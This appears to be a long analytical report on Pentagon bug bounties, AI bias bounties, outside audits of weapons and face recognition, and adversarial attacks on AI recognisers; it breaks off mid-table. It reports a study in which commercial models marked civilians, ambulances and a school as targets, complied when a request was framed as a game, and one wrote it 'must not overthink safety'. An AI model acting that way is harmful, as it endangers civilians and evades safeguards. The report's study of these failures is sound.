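The department opened its first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, on April 18, 2016. It covered five public websites, including defense.gov, but no critical networks. The department hired HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for businesses, to recruit testers, triage reports and make payments. HackerOne also arranged background checks through another firm. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, hiring a company helped reassure testers who feared that the Pentagon was building a database of hackers.

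The first report came in after 13 minutes. By the time the bounty closed in May, 1,410 people had registered and the organisers had received 1,189 reports, according to a Department of Defense account. About 250 people sent all the reports. The organisers accepted 138 reports (about 12%) as valid and unique.

The contract cost $150,000, or about $1,090 for each accepted flaw, and about half of the money went to testers. The department estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a similar audit. The $150,000 probably leaves out the salaries of the staff who stood by to make repairs, but the bounty still looks cheaper than an audit.

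The department then signed two larger contracts. HackerOne would run bounties on public websites, while Synack, another security company, would have a smaller group of highly vetted researchers test more sensitive internal systems. In 2017 a 17-year-old American reported 30 flaws to the Hack the Air Force bounty, according to U.S. Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon*.

Some bounties went beyond websites. In Hack the Proxy, testers examined the equipment that connects staff to the department's networks, such as virtual private networks and remote desktops. They found 31 flaws, one critical and nine high-severity, according to HSToday's *Cyber Command’s Bug Bounty Program Uncovers More Than 30 Vulnerabilities*.

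### The standing disclosure programme

Researchers who noticed a flaw in a Pentagon website between bounties had no safe way to report it until November 2016, when the department started its Vulnerability Disclosure Program. Anyone in the world can send a report at any time, and those who follow the rules receive legal protection but normally no payment. In January 2021, officials expanded the program from public websites to all publicly accessible information systems, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

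By the end of April 2026, the programme had received 59,698 reports and processed 33,086 that it considered actionable, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026). That month's best researcher had found an unprotected interface that exposed usernames and scrambled passwords, including administrators'. Others reported that some department computers ran a version of Grafana, a program for displaying data, that could let an intruder run commands.

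Both are serious software flaws that an outsider can find from an ordinary internet connection. A target recogniser inside a drone has no public address, so the programme does not reach it. A parallel scheme for defence contractors covers their public web systems but not the weapons they build. The contractor scheme received 231 reports in 2025, of which 128 were actionable, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Myte Byte*.

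### What the counts can prove

The department's earlier security tests had covered similar targets and found none of the 138 flaws from 2016, so they had missed a lot. The count does not show how many flaws were left when the bounty closed, because a high count could mean either that testers had found nearly everything or that the websites had so many flaws that anyone who looked would find one.

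Duplicate reports can help to tell these cases apart. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for flaws. If one group of testers finds *n*₁ flaws, a second group finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws appear on both lists, the total number is roughly

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

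In the invented example below, two bounties would announce the same result, 60 different flaws.

| | Bounty A | Bounty B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the first group finds | 40 | 32 |
| Flaws the second group finds | 40 | 32 |
| Flaws both groups find | 20 | 4 |
| Different flaws found | 60 | 60 |
| Estimated total | 80 | 256 |
| Estimated number still hidden | 20 | 196 |

In bounty A, the first group had already found half of the flaws that the second group found, so it had probably found about half of all the flaws. In bounty B, the two groups found few of the same flaws, which suggests that most are still undiscovered.

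The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the groups work independently. Testers tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate is therefore better treated as a rough minimum, though it may be too high if the two groups have very different skills.

The published totals for Hack the Pentagon don't separate duplicate reports from mistaken ones. HackerOne filtered out both to save the department hundreds of hours of work. This made sense for repairing websites, but it removed the best evidence of how many flaws remained. The dates of the valid reports would also help estimate that number. If testers were still finding new flaws as quickly in the last week as in the first, they were probably far from finding them all.

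Low report counts are also hard to interpret, as they were for the banks' PIN processors. If a bounty on a drone's radio produced two reports, the radio might be well built, or the testers might have lacked the equipment to study it.

### The F-15's data station

The Air Force came closer to testing a weapon in August 2019, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. It gave seven vetted hackers access to the Trusted Aircraft Information Download Station, which collects data from an F-15 fighter's cameras and sensors during flight. Synack brought the hackers to a hotel suite, where they had two days to work on five of the devices, which cost about $20,000 each. Marks (2019), in *Hackers just found serious vulnerabilities in a U.S. military fighter jet*, described them attacking the devices with malware, pliers and screwdrivers.

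The hackers found flaws that could have shut the station down completely. The Air Force had tried to fix some of them after the same group tested the station the previous November without being allowed to touch it. Taking the boxes apart this time let the hackers imitate an enemy who had infiltrated a component supplier.

Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, had expected bad results but was surprised by how the hackers got in. He said they used ports and functions in suppliers' parts that nobody had switched off (Pomerleau, 2019, *How hackers breached an Air Force system*). The Air Force had never told its contractors to look for these, and the contractors did not know what their suppliers' parts could do.

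Publishing the station's design might not have revealed these flaws, because a function that nobody specified may not appear in the design documents. The hackers benefited more from physical access to the hardware. A military programme could therefore gain a lot by lending equipment to a few vetted people, even if it keeps the documents secret.

The hackers tested boxes in a hotel, not a complete aircraft, so they could not show whether an intruder could get from the station into the F-15's other systems. Roper wanted vetted hackers to look for such routes in a whole plane at an air base the following year, but the Air Force does not appear to have published results from such a test. He also told Marks that some contractors own the software in their systems and won't let the Air Force open it to outside testers, so contracts prevent some tests that officials would allow.

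The hackers were also looking for software flaws. Nobody asked them whether a painted pattern could fool a program that analyses the F-15's pictures.

### Hacking a satellite

Roper also planned to let hackers test the ground control system of a military satellite. The Space Force and the Air Force Research Laboratory instead developed Hack-A-Sat, an annual contest that became more realistic over four years. Teams began with satellite hardware on the ground and moved on to a software simulation. In August 2023 they attacked a real satellite in orbit, according to Satellite Evolution Group (2023).

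The satellite, Moonlighter, was about the size of a toaster and built for hacking contests. Its builders gave it no propulsion so that a team that took control could not move it into another satellite's path (Air Force Research Laboratory, *Hack-A-Sat’s Moonlighter satellite deploys to low earth orbit*). Five teams reached the final after beating more than 700 others, according to IT Brew's *Hackers compete to break into the Space Force’s Moonlighter satellite* (2023). Seven of the final's nine challenges involved hacking Moonlighter, and an Italian team won (Breaking Defense, 2023).

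Hack-A-Sat's organisers could admit foreigners because the contest's satellite, Moonlighter, had no military mission. For the same reason, the contest reveals little about the satellites the armed forces depend on. Teams scored points on challenges the organisers set, so the results are a better measure of the teams' skill than of how many flaws military satellites have. But the contest gave hundreds of teams practice with space systems, and some of their members may later test operational ones.

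A similar contest could test target recognisers, using an expendable drone and a network trained on public pictures. Like GARD's public tools, it would teach people useful methods without showing whether the military version works.

### The AI bounty that Congress ordered

In December 2023, Congress told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), since renamed the Super Intelligence Office, to develop a bug bounty for AI models within 180 days. The requirement is in section 1542 of the annual defence act (U.S. Congress, *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")*, 2023).

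The office had to develop the programme but did not have to run it. Under the act, the office "may carry out" the bounty, but the section explicitly does not require it to do so before the department uses a model. The work also depended on funding from Congress. Senator Mike Rounds's original bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023* (2023), also left the decision to run the bounty to the office, but it required every contract to allow for participation in the bounty. The final act requires this only "as may be appropriate".

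No public bounty is known to have resulted from section 1542. The office also had to brief the congressional defence committees on its plans within a year, so their members may know more than the public.

Even a full programme would probably not have covered the target recogniser. Congress limited the bounty to "foundational" models, which it defined as generative models trained on broad collections of unlabelled data. That definition covers the models behind chatbots but normally excludes a network trained on labelled pictures to recognise tanks.

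The same act required a separate study of weaknesses in military applications of AI, which could include a recogniser. The final report was due within a year and had to be unclassified, but officials could put sensitive findings in a classified annex.

### Paying people to find bias

CDAO started a smaller bounty on a chatbot on January 29, 2024. Testers looked for bias in an open-source language model, and the office offered $24,000 in prizes, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*. Bugcrowd, a bounty company, and ConductorAI, a software firm, ran the contest.

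Anyone could try to qualify. The first 35 researchers to produce five valid findings each then competed for the money, most of which went to the top three. Researchers typed in requests that someone in the department might plausibly make, such as choosing people from a list for officer training. A finding counted if the model favoured or discriminated against a group that American law protects, for example on grounds of sex, race, age or pregnancy.

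In *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, the contest's winner, securingdev, reports submitting 150 findings. In one, the model chose the same three of five people ten times in a row. Five people can form ten groups of three, so the chance of this happening at random is about one in a billion, though the winner calculated only that it was below 0.06%. Repetition alone doesn't prove bias, because a chatbot may keep giving its most likely answer, whatever made that answer likely. A stronger test is to change the candidates' names or sexes but not their qualifications, and check whether the choice changes. The winner eventually adopted a method of this kind, changing one factor and holding the others constant.

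The judges had no established scale for such findings. According to securingdev, they rejected some because the model hedged with words such as "might" or "likely", and others because the client did not consider the answer biased. About a dozen findings they had first accepted became "Not Applicable" after the winner asked them to correct the priority. The organisers changed some rules before the final round.

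They also rejected a malfunction in which the model, asked about abortion policy, began to answer and then repeated the word "rules" over and over. This was outside the contest's scope because it was not bias, although an office planning to use the model would want to know about it.

Website flaws seldom cause such disputes, because a tester who can read the administrator's password has clearly found a flaw. A bounty for a target recogniser would be more like the bias contest, because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as breaking one. The organisers would also have to decide whether 50 painted patterns that fool the recogniser for the same reason count as 50 findings or one.

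CDAO promised that a second bias bounty would soon follow. The official announcement of a later exercise, in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, mentions a test with a financial bounty in spring 2024, but that test may have been the end of the first contest.

### Doctors testing chatbots

In that later exercise, which the Pentagon announced in January 2025, more than 200 people compared how well three popular language models summarised a doctor's notes and answered medical questions. They logged more than 800 potential weaknesses and biases. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, organised the exercise.

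Officials called the test crowdsourced, but the participants were largely volunteer clinicians and healthcare analysts from the military health system, not outsiders trying to break the AI for money. They used fictional cases to protect patients. They were well placed to notice a dangerous omission in a summary, which a professional hacker might have missed.

The office hid the models' names from participants to prevent bias and did not release them afterwards. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some findings involved demographic bias but gave few other details (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’*). Outsiders therefore can't tell which model did worst, how many of the 800 findings were serious, or how many describe the same underlying problem. The total is about four findings per participant, and it would probably have been higher if the office had invited 400 people.

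The office planned to turn the findings into standard tests for future products and to write a playbook so other parts of the department could run similar exercises. The tests could be more useful than the number of findings, because developers could run them on each new version of a model.

### No known bounty for weapon AI

No public bounty is known to have covered a target recogniser or any other AI in a weapon. The public AI exercises tested chatbots, and the bounties closest to weapons tested conventional software and electronics. A private contest may have covered AI in a weapon. The department had held about a dozen private contests on sensitive systems by August 2019, and the researchers who took part had signed nondisclosure agreements.

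The Defense Digital Service had the most experience of running bounties. In December 2023 it started a year-long bounty in which invited researchers tested its own public websites, according to CDAO's *Continuous Bounty* (2023). Almost all of its staff resigned in 2025, blaming pressure from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, and the unit was due to close by May. TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning* reported that CDAO would take over many of the unit's duties.

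On October 23, 2026, the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, which speeds up security approval for companies that want to sell software to the Army. The Army plans to add leading AI models to the testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). This testing could find software flaws in a drone's ground station before the Army buys it, but the project does not invite outsiders to attack a recogniser. A Senate bill from the same month would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

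Allied countries have also concentrated on ordinary computer systems. Singapore's defence ministry held its first bounty in 2018 and Britain's in 2021, both through HackerOne. In July 2026, Latvia's defence ministry proposed a law that would let researchers probe the systems of essential services and critical infrastructure, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure. None of these is known to have included weapon AI.

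### Reports written by AI

AI has made it much easier to write a convincing bug report, whether or not the bug exists. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 after receiving a large number of worthless AI-written reports. Someone can generate such a report in a minute, but a maintainer may need hours to show that it is wrong.

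AI tools also find many real flaws. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse*, the security company Mandiant described in August 2026 a system of AI agents that had found more than 100 critical flaws in two days during a single investigation. Even accurate reports can be a burden at that rate. The newsletter had reported in July that the volume of disclosures was overwhelming software maintainers.

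The Pentagon's disclosure programme had seen no such surge by spring. It received an average of about 312 reports a month from October 2025 to April 2026, down from about 376 in the previous seven months. The earlier figures are in the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *VDP BugBytes Sep2025* (2025). One possible reason is that the programme normally pays nothing, so people have little to gain by sending it bad reports. Its researchers also usually test systems from outside, while many AI tools work best when they can read the source code.

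Some companies are paying more for good reports. According to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 in November 2026 and planned a security sprint in which outside researchers would use AI. That reward is more than the entire cost of Hack the Pentagon and about seven times the prize money in the bias contest. A researcher who can break advanced AI systems would need a reason other than money to enter a contest like the bias contest.

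## What have outsiders found without access to the design?

Unlike bounty testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission, some outsiders have judged systems uninvited, working from television footage, leaked documents or a product that anyone can query. Their findings depended largely on how much of the system's behaviour they could observe.

### Patriot missiles on television

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and crews tried to shoot them down with American Patriot missiles. President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Patriot factory that the missile had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. An Army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky.

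The Patriots of that time exploded near a Scud and sprayed it with fragments, which might destroy the warhead, knock the missile off course or do nothing. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up in flight and landed as duds, so a broken Scud on the ground was poor evidence that a Patriot had damaged it.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor of technology and security policy, relied heavily on 140 videos that television crews shot during the war. If a bright object kept falling after the Patriot exploded, and a flash followed on the ground, the warhead had probably survived. Postol concluded that the Patriots had destroyed no Scud warheads and had not reduced the damage in the areas they defended.

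The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, asked experts from universities, industry and government about this method. According to its report *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), they considered the videos unreliable because the pictures lacked depth and were often poor, the crews had missed parts of some engagements, and the cameras recorded too few frames per second.

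American television cameras recorded about 30 frames a second. If a Patriot and a Scud approached each other at 3 kilometres a second, the distance between them changed by up to 100 metres from one frame to the next. A Patriot had to explode much closer than that to do serious damage, so a video could not show whether an explosion was lethal or a near miss. But it could show a miss of several hundred metres, or a warhead exploding on the ground. The lack of depth also matters less for wide misses, because two objects can be much farther apart than they look but not closer together, provided the analyst knows roughly how far they are from the camera. The videos were therefore better evidence of failure than of success. Jeremiah Sullivan and five other physicists reviewed the public argument in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999) and judged the videos useful despite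 their limits.

GAO had better access than Postol and also found the Army's claims too high. In April 1992, it testified to Congress in *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) that the Patriot project manager's two main documents did not support his claim of 70% success. The Army then estimated that Patriots had destroyed the warhead in about 52% of engagements. That September, GAO's full report, also called *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence of a kill, such as Patriot fragments in a disabled Scud, in only about 9% of engagements. In another 16%, the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. If there were about 46 engagements, the Army's estimate equals about 24 destroyed warheads, and GAO found strong evidence for about four.

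Postol was right that the Army could not support its figures, but those four or so cases count against his claim that Patriots destroyed no warheads. The Army had never collected the performance data that would have settled the dispute, so secrecy hid little. The Army still tried to classify Postol's analysis, according to *Critic Accuses Pentagon Of Trying To Silence Him* (Abel, 2000).

The videos also could not explain the Patriot's worst known failure. On February 25, 1991, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery there did not fire because a timing error made it search for the Scud in the wrong place. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer cut the number off after 24 bits, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error was

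3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) found that the Army had received Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy two weeks before the Dhahran attack. Israel was outside the American programme, but it had its own Patriots and could record how they performed. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

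The Army later introduced a Patriot missile designed to hit its target directly. Work on that technology had begun before the war, so the critics were not solely responsible for the change. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army again claimed a perfect record. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a think tank, disputed this using the Army's own report, which documented 23 Iraqi launches and nine intercepts, according to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003). Dividing nine by 23 would understate the Patriot's success rate, since one of the Iraqi missiles exploded shortly after launch. But critics and the Army could now argue about which launches to count, whereas in 1991 nobody could reliably count the destroyed warheads.

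### A warhead among decoys

Postol's next dispute was about a system that television crews could not film. The United States was developing interceptors to destroy long-range missile warheads in space. An enemy could release balloons and other decoys alongside a warhead, and with no air to slow them, light decoys would travel as fast as the warhead. The interceptor therefore needed software to distinguish the warhead from the decoys.

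In June 1997, a rocket in Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A) carried a Boeing infrared sensor into space to observe, but not hit, a mock warhead and at least eight decoys. Afterwards, software from the contractor TRW extracted features from each object's infrared signal, compared them with predictions for each type of object, and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. TRW reported that the software ranked the mock warhead first.

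In February 1996, Nira Schwartz, an engineer at TRW, had told the company that a planned addition to the software, the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor, could not extract the features it needed. TRW fired her in March, and in April she sued, alleging that the company had misled the government. She later extended the suit to cover the main software and the flight test. TRW dropped the filter before the test, saying that the interceptor's computer lacked the speed and memory to run it.

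Two groups with access to secret data then reviewed the main software on the Pentagon's behalf. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (GAO-02-125, 2002), the contractor Nichols Research found that the software met Boeing's requirements in nearly all cases. But Nichols had tested it on simulated objects and given it perfect knowledge of how they would look. A Pentagon criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the programme asked for a second review by five scientists from government-funded research centres, two of them from MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

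The programme gave the five scientists two months. In January 1999 they reported that the software was well designed and worked properly. They also called it fragile, because its performance could fall sharply if real objects did not match the predictions. They used signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, rather than the sensor's raw data, and these covered 17 of about 54 seconds. They built their predictions from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. In March the Justice Department, relying mainly on the two reviews, declined to join Schwartz's lawsuit.

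Postol obtained a draft of the scientists' report from Schwartz. A Pentagon investigator had blacked out words, equations and graph labels to remove secrets. In May 2000, Postol wrote to the White House that nothing in the signals could distinguish the warhead from the decoys. He alleged that the programme and its contractors had tampered with the data to hide this, and later alleged that officials had made future tests easier for the same reason.

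### What each side got wrong

GAO examined Postol's allegations in GAO-02-124, a second report titled *Missile Defense* (2002). The sensor had not cooled to the intended temperature, and its noisy power supply produced signals that looked like objects. False alarms exceeded Boeing's limit by more than 200 to 1. Boeing and TRW had disclosed the main problems to the programme office by April 1998, but one of their reports still called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent". GAO found no fraud, but it could not confirm that the software had worked, because no one had independently verified TRW's claim.

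The later tests did become easier. The programme had planned to use nine objects in its first two attempts to intercept a mock warhead, but used only the warhead and one large balloon. Officials said they were following the advice of an expert panel, which wanted the interceptor to hit simple targets reliably first. That is a sensible way to develop a difficult weapon, but a hit in such a test is little evidence that the interceptor can tell a warhead from decoys.

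Brendan Godfrey, who directed the Air Force's basic research office, later investigated the Lincoln Laboratory scientists, with full access to the secret data. Godfrey (2007), in *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members*, found no misconduct, but he found that the programme's and contractors' claims about telling warheads from decoys "seem overly broad" and that the data did not fully support them. He also thought the scientists should have discussed the sensor's problems.

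Some critics believed that up to 11 more seconds of usable data would have shown the software choosing a decoy. An analysis for Godfrey found about seven usable seconds. In those seconds, the software still ranked the warhead first, although the probability it assigned to one decoy rose significantly near the end.

Postol was wrong to insist that the signals had no dominant frequency for the Kalman filter to find. Godfrey's review found one in the sensor data, though it was not obvious in the graphs Postol apparently had. The FBI also traced some of the discrepancies he reported to his blacked-out copy, which was "missing crucial scientific information". A full copy might have prevented some of these mistakes, which made his stronger objections easier to dismiss. Postol told The Tech (2007), MIT's student newspaper, that Godfrey's report "basically verifies every allegation I have made",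 which is hard to reconcile with what Godfrey wrote about the frequency.

GAO's reports are also disputed. Subrata Ghoshroy, the lead technical analyst on its team, complained in a letter to a congressman. According to Ghoshroy (2005), Congress had asked whether the contractors falsified or covered up data, but GAO's management changed the question to whether they had disclosed the key results. He accused GAO of withholding evidence of wrongdoing. GAO's management denied this.

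The disputed software never entered service because the programme chose Raytheon's interceptor over Boeing's. The Pentagon and the contractors therefore called GAO's findings irrelevant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*. But decoys remained a problem for any design. Ghoshroy wrote that none of the 12 flight tests after the two early sensor tests had assessed whether the system could pick out a warhead under realistic conditions.

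### MIT's blocked investigation

MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, so in 2001 Postol asked the university to investigate the scientists' report. Edward Crawley, an MIT professor with a clearance, spent nine months on a preliminary inquiry. In his first draft, he found no evidence of misconduct and concluded that no investigation was needed. After Postol responded in detail, Crawley removed that conclusion and listed six open questions.

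MIT then proposed outside investigators with the necessary clearances. In May 2003 the Missile Defense Agency refused to show them the documents. Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues (2006) explain in *Report to the Provost* that the agency accepted a need to know only if someone's work was "essential" to a classified contract or programme.

The agency also classified Crawley's report, including the six questions. A critical account in The Tech (2008) said the inquiry's findings were unclassified. Postol thought MIT could investigate without secret documents. MIT replied that investigators needed the documents both to identify the questions and to answer them, and Godfrey later agreed that access had been necessary.

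The impasse lasted 33 months, until the Defense Department began its own investigation under Godfrey in February 2006. By the time he reported, a key participant had died, and others had retired or forgotten details. Canizares and colleagues blamed the trouble on both secrecy and Postol, whose allegations kept changing and who repeatedly broke confidentiality.

Schwartz did not get an answer in court either. In January 2003 the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. The next month, the court dismissed her suit against TRW and a similar one against Raytheon.

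### When secrecy protects the programme

Postol accused the Pentagon of using classification to silence him. GAO's *DOD Security Classification* (2001) concluded that officials had followed the rules. The investigator who blacked out secrets in the scientists' draft had missed some and had not asked the missile-defence office to check his work, so Postol's letter to the White House contained classified information.

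The rules still put Postol in a difficult position. In June 2000, three security agents brought a classified letter to his office that explained which information was secret. He refused to read it because he believed that doing so would prevent him from criticising the programme in public. Outsiders who have never seen the secrets can speak more freely than those who have, but they are also more likely to be wrong.

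In other cases, classification looks more like protection from embarrassment. In August 2000 Philip Coyle, then the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, made 50 recommendations for improving missile-defence tests. A House subcommittee voted to put his report on its hearing record, and Congress had a copy by June 2001. In March 2004, two members of Congress asked why the Pentagon had since classified the recommendations, according to the Committee on Government Reform's *National Missile Defense*. GAO's *Missile Defense*, an unclassified update of a secret 2003 report, found that the Pentagon planned to begin fielding the system that September, before it had finished acting on many of the recommendations.

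There may have been a security reason to classify the report. Coyle wanted tests over more regions, for example, and an enemy might infer from this which flight paths were untested. But Congress had held the report for almost three years, so classifying it in 2004 gave little protection against any government that had already obtained it. Classification also made the recommendations harder for critics to discuss just before the system's debut.

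Secrecy can also leave exaggerated claims unchallenged for years. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a declassified review of the Gulf War air campaign, found that many claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify. The public had heard the claims for six years without being able to check them against GAO's evidence.

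Officials can often remove the dangerous details and publish the rest. GAO's draft report on IFT-1A was classified Secret, but the Defense Department said that minor changes would make it unclassified. The published version leaves out the exact limit for false alarms but says that the sensor exceeded it by more than 200 to 1. A similar report on a target recogniser could say that it missed its accuracy requirement without naming the vehicles or weather that caused the errors. An enemy would learn that the recogniser had weaknesses but would still have to find them.

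### Face recognition under a public audit

Outsiders can find flaws more easily when they can query a system. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They did not know the programs' training data or inner workings. They submitted photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and compared the errors for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned men and women.

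Microsoft's program was wrong about 6.3% of all the faces, but its error rate was 20.8% for darker-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned men. Programs from IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were wrong about more than a third of the darker-skinned women.

The researchers told the companies before publishing. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test on newer versions and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

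| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit improved within months, and Amazon and Kairos did worse than any of them. This suggests but does not prove that public criticism led to repairs. The first audit did not cover Amazon and Kairos, so they might have been improving too, from a worse start. The follow-up also used the same photographs, so a company could have improved its score on faces like these without doing as well on others. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% from its own test on similar pictures, far below the 17% the outsiders measured.

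Amazon objected, fairly, that labelling a face as male or female is a different task from matching it to a person's identity, so the audit did not show how well matching worked. In 2019, US government tests on hidden images found that many matching algorithms wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, although some of the most accurate showed little difference.

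Later outside tests found faults that the original audit had not looked for. Samuel Dooley and colleagues, in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), added blur, noise and other damage to photographs and submitted them to services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The services failed more often on older people and people with darker skin. Similarly, a target recogniser might still fail on one kind of tank in fog after its errors on clear pictures of that tank had been fixed.

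Buolamwini and Gebru could do all this because the companies sold access to anyone. Outsiders could not do the same with a vehicle recogniser that only the Army can query, even if its errors were just as uneven and as easy to measure.

### Commercial models asked to find targets

The armed forces also use AI models that the public can query. The US military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude for targeting in its 2026 war with Iran. AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decisions, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026).

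In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI published its own tests. Its *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three exercises using 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

In one exercise, researchers built a three-dimensional battlefield modelled on eastern Ukraine and had models mark targets in almost 200 views from attack, bomber and observer drones. The scene contained soldiers and armoured vehicles, along with civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. The models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated as targets.

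Another exercise tested whether a model would stop after seeing the results of its work. The model surveyed a battlefield from a drone and reported whether people were visible. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model then saw a picture of the aftermath. In one version, it also chose where the drone went next. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations and saw the aftermath of 20 of its reports. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, wrote that people were lying on the ground and that it "must not overthink safety", then reported a person below.

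The third exercise used real satellite pictures of Minab, Iran, where an elementary school stands next to a military complex. An American strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, mostly children. Many of the models marked the school as a target.

Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half of the models tested identified targets as soon as the researchers asked, and that almost all did so when told the request was for a game. None of the companies' separate filters blocked a request.

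Vals AI mainly measured whether models would help, which is a narrower test than the headlines suggest. An army that bought a model for targeting would see a refusal as the fault. Such a buyer would care more about the marks on civilians and the school, but Vals AI did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of war. Most of the drone pictures were computer-generated, and a model may treat an artificial ambulance differently from a real one.

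Because of secrecy, outsiders can't tell how well the study's findings apply to actual operations. They don't know which version of a model the military uses, what instructions the model receives, or how carefully people check its answers. An officer with a current map might immediately reject a mark on the school, or might approve it along with a hundred others. Vals AI says it did not test performance in real US military workflows.

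The study is less than three weeks old, so it is too early to say whether it has changed anything. Vals AI could repeat the exercises on later public models, as Raji and Buolamwini did with face recognition. Even if the error rates fell, outsiders would not know whether the Pentagon had installed the improved versions.

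## How much does secrecy protect an AI model from attack?

An enemy facing a secret target recogniser can watch what the system does but cannot inspect its design, much as with the outsiders who questioned missile defence. Researchers can measure how much this hinders an attack by varying what the attacker knows about an AI model and comparing the results. They have mostly used civilian models that detect pedestrians, cars and road signs, and no comparable figures for military recognisers appear to be public.

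### Why attacks carry over between models

White-box attackers do best because they can calculate the model's gradient and test patterns in private, where they lose only some computing time, and not a tank, if a pattern fails.

An attacker without the model's weights can develop an attack on a substitute model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, explain that this can work because different networks often pick out similar features for the same task. Two networks trained on photographs of tanks may both rely on the gun barrel and the outline of the turret, even if their developers worked separately. A pattern that disguises those features from one network may also disguise them from the other.

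Liu and colleagues measure how alike two models are by comparing their gradients. If *g*ₐ is the substitute's gradient for a picture and *g*ᵦ is the target's, their similarity is

*S* = (*g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ) / (|*g*ₐ| |*g*ᵦ|)

*S* is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. If an attacker makes the small change that lowers the substitute's score fastest, the target's score falls by about *S* times as much as a white-box attacker could achieve with a change of the same size. If *S* is 0.3, the attacker gets 30% of the possible effect, and if *S* is negative, the target's score rises. The formula is only a rough guide to large changes, such as painting a roof.

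Attackers can also fit a pattern too closely to their substitute model. According to Liu and colleagues, success often falls sharply when attackers use such a pattern against an unknown model.

Query access helps attackers correct these mistakes, because each answer from the real model shows whether a change worked. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack on object detectors that needs only their scores. But query-based attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries for each altered picture, according to *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025). The black-box attack in *IAP* (2025) needed at most 12,000.

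An enemy that gets one observation from each of ten drone flights a day would need more than three years to make 12,000 observations. If it captured a working drone that processes 30 pictures a second, it would need less than seven minutes.

### Success with and without the weights

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested patches, patterns that people wear to hide from a pedestrian detector. They tried seven earlier patches built against the detector YOLO-v2, and a stronger one of their own, on other detectors.

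| Detector | People missed with the seven earlier patches | People missed with the new patch |
|---|---|---|
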